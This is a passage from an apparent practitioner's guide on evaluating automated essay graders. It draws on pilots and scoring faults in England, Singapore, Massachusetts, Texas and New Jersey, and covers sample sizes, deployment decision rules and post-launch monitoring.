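Each teacher marked the equivalent of six or seven scripts, and the schools had their results within two weeks of the exam. The company calls the pilots "very successful" and says heads of department found the marks accurate, but it gives no accuracy figures. Heads who judge marks they have already seen may also anchor on them, as raters do when asked whether an AI's score is reasonable.

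The teachers' blind marks could provide better evidence, but the software used them to adjust the scale, so its agreement with them would look too good. In a later round, the company could set some marks aside for testing. If each of 14 schools held back 20 marked answers, the total of 280 would be enough to measure an agreement rate of 85% to within about 4 percentage points. No More Marking's *Double Marker*, a guide for schools, announces a second round with 50 schools in autumn 2026 and a third in January 2027.

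### Singapore's Markly

The pilot of Markly, the Singapore education ministry's marking tool, tests its feedback more than its marks. Tushara reports that one English teacher marked three to five scripts in detail so that the tool could imitate his feedback. After two weeks, his class was on its sixth draft of an assignment. He expects the whole process to take three weeks and says marking six rounds by hand would take most of a term.

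Teachers edit or reject Markly's suggestions before pupils see them. Markly can also give grades, but one teacher chose to grade the final work himself. The ministry is collecting feedback from schools and will assess the results before deciding how and when to use Markly. The ministry has not published accuracy figures.

A pilot like this could produce useful data at little cost if the software recorded how often teachers changed or rejected a comment. If they rejected 12% of comments on argument but only 2% of those on spelling, the ministry would know to improve the comments on argument first. A low rejection rate would be harder to interpret, since busy teachers may approve comments without reading them closely. The ministry could check this by having other teachers review a sample of the approved comments.

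### The Massachusetts fault

In 2025, an automated grader gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, or 0.19%, in Massachusetts's state tests. According to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed in mid-July that some pupils' scores didn't fit their essays, and told the principal and district leaders. The district's assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, read three of the essays. One score seemed to be off by one point and another by two. The third essay had a score of 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6.

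The state had sent districts preliminary results so that they could report problems before families saw them. After this problem was reported, the state's testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and rescored the affected essays. The score distributions of randomly chosen batches were also rechecked. The state says it resolved the matter in early August and blames a "temporary technical issue", but it has not said publicly what went wrong. The fault affected 1,400 essays in 145 districts, an average of almost ten per district, although the article gives the average as one or two pupils.

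Massachusetts took its time introducing automated scoring. The Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Update on Automated Test Scoring* (2019) shows that officials had been discussing and studying it since 2018. According to the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, the scoring engine is trained on thousands of essays that people have marked. In grades 3 to 8, roughly ages 8 to 14, the engine gives the first score and people also mark 10% of the essays as a check. In grade 10, a person and the engine both mark every essay.

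If people had checked a random 10% of the essays, they would have read about 75,000, including about 140 of the faulty ones. If people and the engine normally gave the same score 70% of the time, 140 extra disagreements would lower that rate only to about 69.8%, and nobody watching the average would notice. A rule that someone must investigate every gap of four points or more would be much more likely to catch an essay that received a 0 but deserved a 6.

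Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking 10% may not be enough for high-stakes results. Checking more would help, but in this case, how the state handled the disagreements it found might have mattered more.

Scoring faults like this predate AI marking. Klein (2006), in *Processing Glitch on SAT Forces Rescoring of Some Tests*, reported that a processing problem had caused some correct answers on a US college admissions test to be marked wrong. About 4,000 students, nearly 1% of those who took that test, received scores that were too low.

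### How many essays it takes to find a rare error

If a fault affects a share p of essays at random, the chance that a pilot of n essays includes none of them is:

chance of missing the fault = (1 − p)ⁿ

For the Massachusetts fault, p is 1,400/750,000, or about 0.00187:

| Essays in the pilot | Chance of including no faulty essay |
|---|---|
| 500 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 15% |
| 1,600 | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.4% |

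A pilot needs about 3/p essays to have a 95% chance of including at least one example of an error that affects a fraction p of essays. For an error that affects one essay in 10,000, that is about 30,000 essays, more than most schools could collect.

Someone also has to recognise the error. A score one point too low looks like an ordinary disagreement, so the 1,600 essays might include a wrongly scored one without anybody noticing. A second marker and a rule for investigating large gaps are therefore as important as the number of essays.

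The calculation assumes that errors are scattered at random, but technical faults often affect a whole batch. Suppose the essays had been processed in 7,500 batches of 100, and the 1,400 errors had filled 14 of them. A pilot of 16 complete batches (1,600 essays) would miss the fault 97% of the time. Taking a few essays from many schools, days and scanners is much safer than taking every essay from a few schools.

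A pilot of any size will miss a fault that starts after the pilot ends. If the Massachusetts issue first arose during live marking, even a perfect trial the year before would not have detected it.

### Routing and rescoring in Texas

Texas has published more than most states about which answers go to human scorers. The state trains its automated scoring engine, which is not a general-purpose language model, on human scores for each question, then tests it on new answers. The engine's scores must agree with human scores as often as human scorers agree with one another, and must have a similar spread.

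The engine scores every English-language answer first. At least 25% then go to people, whose scores replace the engine's. The state sends people the answers on which the engine has low confidence, often because they fall between two scores. It also sends them odd answers, such as those that are too short, off-topic, mostly copied or full of words missing from the training set. The engine will agree with people less often on these borderline and odd answers than on the rest. Some of the answers people read should therefore be a random sample, so that the state can measure how well the engine scores ordinary work.

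Districts can ask for a human rescore, and many now do. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports 2,758 requests to rescore written answers on reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. Rescoring raised more than 13,300 reading scores in 2026, about 21% of the requests.

That 21% is not the engine's error rate. Scores can't fall on review, and the Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events* explains that a district pays $50 if a score doesn't improve, so districts send the essays that seem most likely to gain. Even a random choice would produce many increases. If two competent people give different scores to 30% of essays, and the second score is higher in half of those cases, 15% of essays would gain from a second reading.

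Of the scores that were raised in 2026, people had originally given 42% and the engine 58%. Since the engine alone scores up to three-quarters of the answers, human scores seem overrepresented among the corrections. This suggests that the engine caused only part of the problem, though it doesn't prove that people are worse markers, because they get the difficult answers.

*Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (The Dallas Morning News, 2025) reports that the Dallas school district sent 5,420 tests for rescoring in 2025 and 35% of the scores rose. Among about 450 tests from third-graders, who are 8 or 9 years old, 85% of the scores rose, compared with about 30% for the other grades. Nearly 40% of the third-grade scores rose by at least four points out of ten. Choosing tests that seemed likely to gain points could explain some of the increases in every grade, but it would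 not easily explain such a large difference between grades. Scores also rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts across Texas sent for rescoring. A team that finds a gap like this between groups in a pilot should stop using the grader for the affected group until it finds the cause.

At one Dallas high school, rescoring raised the scores of 22 out of 59 tests and moved seven pupils from failing to passing. Some of them no longer had to take remedial English. Dallas would have paid about $176,000 in fees for the tests that didn't improve, and the school's principal doubted that many parents would risk $50 themselves.

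A group of districts sued the state over its testing system, partly because of computer scoring, and lost in July 2025. The judge reasoned that rescoring can show whether a person and the engine agree, but not necessarily which of them is right. That is true of a single essay, but if several people had rescored a random sample blind, the state could have estimated how often the engine scored too high and how often too low.

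Texas has since made some rescoring automatic. Under the Texas Education Agency's notice *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*, people rescore the essay of any pupil who is one point below the next level. This began with the December 2025 end-of-course tests, although state law doesn't require it until 2027–28. The rule directs human effort to the pupils for whom one point matters most, and families don't have to pay for the rescore. But it would miss a pupil whose essay was given a 0 instead of a 6 if their total score was several points below the next level.

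Simple scoring rules need checking too. Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) describes the state's annual expert review of answers in which pupils type a number, word or phrase. An official said the experts might, for example, accept "ferst" for "first". About 27,200 pupils gained credit, 1.7% of more than 1.6 million exams. The essay engine had scored none of the reviewed answers.

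### New Jersey's 2026 programme

New Jersey introduced new state tests in spring 2026, with automated scoring for most of the writing. Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests* reports that the contractor, Cambium, expected to send 25% of responses to human scorers, including those its system flagged as unusual or borderline. The year before, the previous system scored about 90% of essays without a human score. Around 2016, a person and a machine both scored every essay.

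Cambium planned to train the new engine on human scores from trial tests that pupils took in October and November. The live tests ran from March to May, after several more months of teaching. Good agreement with human scores on the autumn essays would therefore not prove that the engine could score the spring essays well. The best check would be to have people mark a random sample of the spring essays and compare their scores with the engine's.

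The state released the results in August and September 2026, according to the New Jersey Department of Education's *Spring 2026 NJGPA-A and NJSLA-A Results and Score Reports*. It does not appear to have published how many responses people scored or how many scores changed on review, so the 25% is only a planned figure.

### Choosing among four outcomes

The team should write its decision rule before parallel marking starts. Suppose a school defines a serious error as an AI mark at least four marks out of 20 away from the median of three teachers. It will accept the grader only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the serious error rate is below 2%. The results could lead to four outcomes:

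| Outcome | When to choose it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | The grader meets every limit, and the rules allow its use without routine review | 9 serious errors in 1,000 essays (interval 0.4% to 1.7%) |
| Deploy with human review | The remaining errors fall in work that people can identify and mark, or the rules require a person | 60 serious errors in 1,000 essays, of which 54 are in the 200 handwritten ones. Teachers mark all the handwritten work |
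| Revise and retest | The team can fix the cause, or the evidence is too thin | 4 serious errors in 400 essays (interval 0.3% to 2.5%) |
| Reject | The grader still fails after an agreed number of attempts, or costs more than it saves | 60 serious errors in 1,000 essays with no pattern, after two revisions |

In the second example, the grader made 6 serious errors on 800 typed essays. The upper end of the interval is about 1.6%, so the grader passes on typed essays. If the school noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, it should confirm it on new essays. For an English GCSE, Ofqual's ban on using AI as the only marker rules out the first outcome, however good the results are.

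The school can test its reviewers with secretly altered marks, as a team can test its raters. If reviewers correct 30 of 40 marks that the school has changed by four or more points, they will probably miss a quarter of serious errors. If they correct only 10, they add little protection, and the school should treat the grading as nearly automatic. The school must restore the altered marks before any pupil sees them.

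There is no agreed share of work that people should check. Massachusetts checks 10% in most grades, Texas sends at least 25% to people, and New Jersey planned to do the same as Texas. Scott Marion of the Center for Assessment, a US consulting organisation, is comfortable with a machine scoring about 80% of writing, according to the Government Technology article on New Jersey. Which essays people read may matter as much as how many, since checking a random 10% reveals different faults from checking the most unusual 10%.

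Rejecting a good grader also has drawbacks. If two teachers make serious errors on 3% of essays, a 2% limit for the AI is stricter than the standard the school meets now. A stricter limit can still be sensible when the AI's errors all fall on one group of pupils, or when one fault could affect every pupil at once. The school should measure the human error rate and record why it set a different limit for the AI.

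The person responsible for the scores should decide whether to deploy the grader, not the supplier or the staff who built it. If the evidence is incomplete on the decision date, human markers should continue marking, because otherwise the grader could be deployed simply because the deadline has passed.

### Monitoring after launch

One check is to mix in essays with known scores, called seeded items, which the grader handles like any others. Suppose a school runs 50 of them every marking day, and the grader normally repeats its earlier mark 98% of the time. One changed mark in a day is normal, but five or more would occur by chance on only about one day in 300, so the team should then pause and investigate. Seeded items can reveal changes in the grader, but not problems with new questions or new kinds of pupil.

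Random double marking checks the AI grader on current work. If teachers blind-mark 100 essays a week, a weekly agreement rate of 85% has a margin of error of 7 points, so a fall to 80% could easily go unnoticed. Pooling four weeks of results cuts the margin to about 3.5 points and would probably reveal the fall. Essays with a very large gap between the two marks should go to a senior marker the same day, whatever the average is.

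Alarms on score distributions take little work because they need no human marks. If 4% of essays normally get a zero, a batch of 500 should have about 20, and more than 33 would rarely occur by chance. The team should run the alarm separately for each question, day and batch. If the 1,400 faulty Massachusetts scores had all been zeros spread evenly across the state, they would have raised the overall share of zeros by less than 0.2 percentage points. In a single batch of 20,000, they could have raised it by 7 points.

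Evaluators need to compare similar groups of pupils to interpret a sudden rise in low scores. Texas AFT, a teachers' union, noted that roughly eight in ten written answers on one English test got zero in the first autumn of automated scoring, up from about a quarter the previous spring, when people scored them all. The state replied that many pupils who take the autumn test have already failed once. The automated scoring and the difference in pupils could both be partly responsible. Having people mark 200 of the zero-scored answers without seeing the automated scores would help to settle the question, because they would also give most of them zero if the pupils were the cause.

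Appeals can find faults that nobody thought to test for, as the Lowell teacher's complaint did. They work best when pupils and teachers can see the essay beside its score, and when appealing is free. But hardly anyone appeals against a mark that is too high, so appeals can't replace random checks. The team should record who or what gave each original score, and compare the share of successful appeals across questions and groups.

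Some changes call for a new validation before the grader continues:

| Change | Minimum new check |
|---|---|
| Model or version | Mark the saved validation set with the old and new versions, then check a fresh sample |
| Prompt | New essays with human ratings |
| Rubric | New human ratings under the new rubric, because the old ones no longer apply |
| Age group, first language or other change in population | New ratings from that group, followed by parallel marking |

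For a small change, such as fixing a typo in the prompt, the seeded items and a few hundred comparisons may be enough. The team should still record the change, since one that looked harmless may later explain a fault.

### Practical obstacles

Deadlines leave little time to investigate problems. Double Marker's timetable allows two working days for the AI judging, five for teachers' marking and two for final checks. If a serious problem appeared on the eighth day, the school would have to delay the marks or release ones that might be unreliable. A school can reduce this pressure by running its first pilot on mock exams and telling parents beforehand that the results may be late.

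The cost of having both people and an AI grade the same essays depends on who grades them now. If teachers are going to mark 2,000 essays anyway, adding AI grading costs about $40 at 2 cents an essay, plus staff time for setup and analysis. If a programme has already replaced most of its human markers, bringing them back is expensive. Texas estimates that scoring everything by hand would take four to five times as many people and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year. Having people score only a random sample would cost much less.

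Schools that volunteer for a pilot rarely represent all schools. Those that join a free pilot may have better scanners, more enthusiastic staff or fewer urgent problems than those that don't. If 14 volunteer schools finish on time, an exam board can't assume that 3,000 others would. It could invite schools at random and pay for their extra work, or at least make sure the pilot includes small schools and schools with weak results or poor equipment. It should also report how many schools dropped out and why.

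Unannounced model updates can make even a careful pilot out of date, and the supplier may withdraw the model before a year-long trial ends. The contract should fix the version where possible, require notice of any change and let the school keep the old version long enough to compare it with the new one. If the supplier won't agree to this, the school can only use seeded items to watch for changes, and it should keep people ready to take over the marking.
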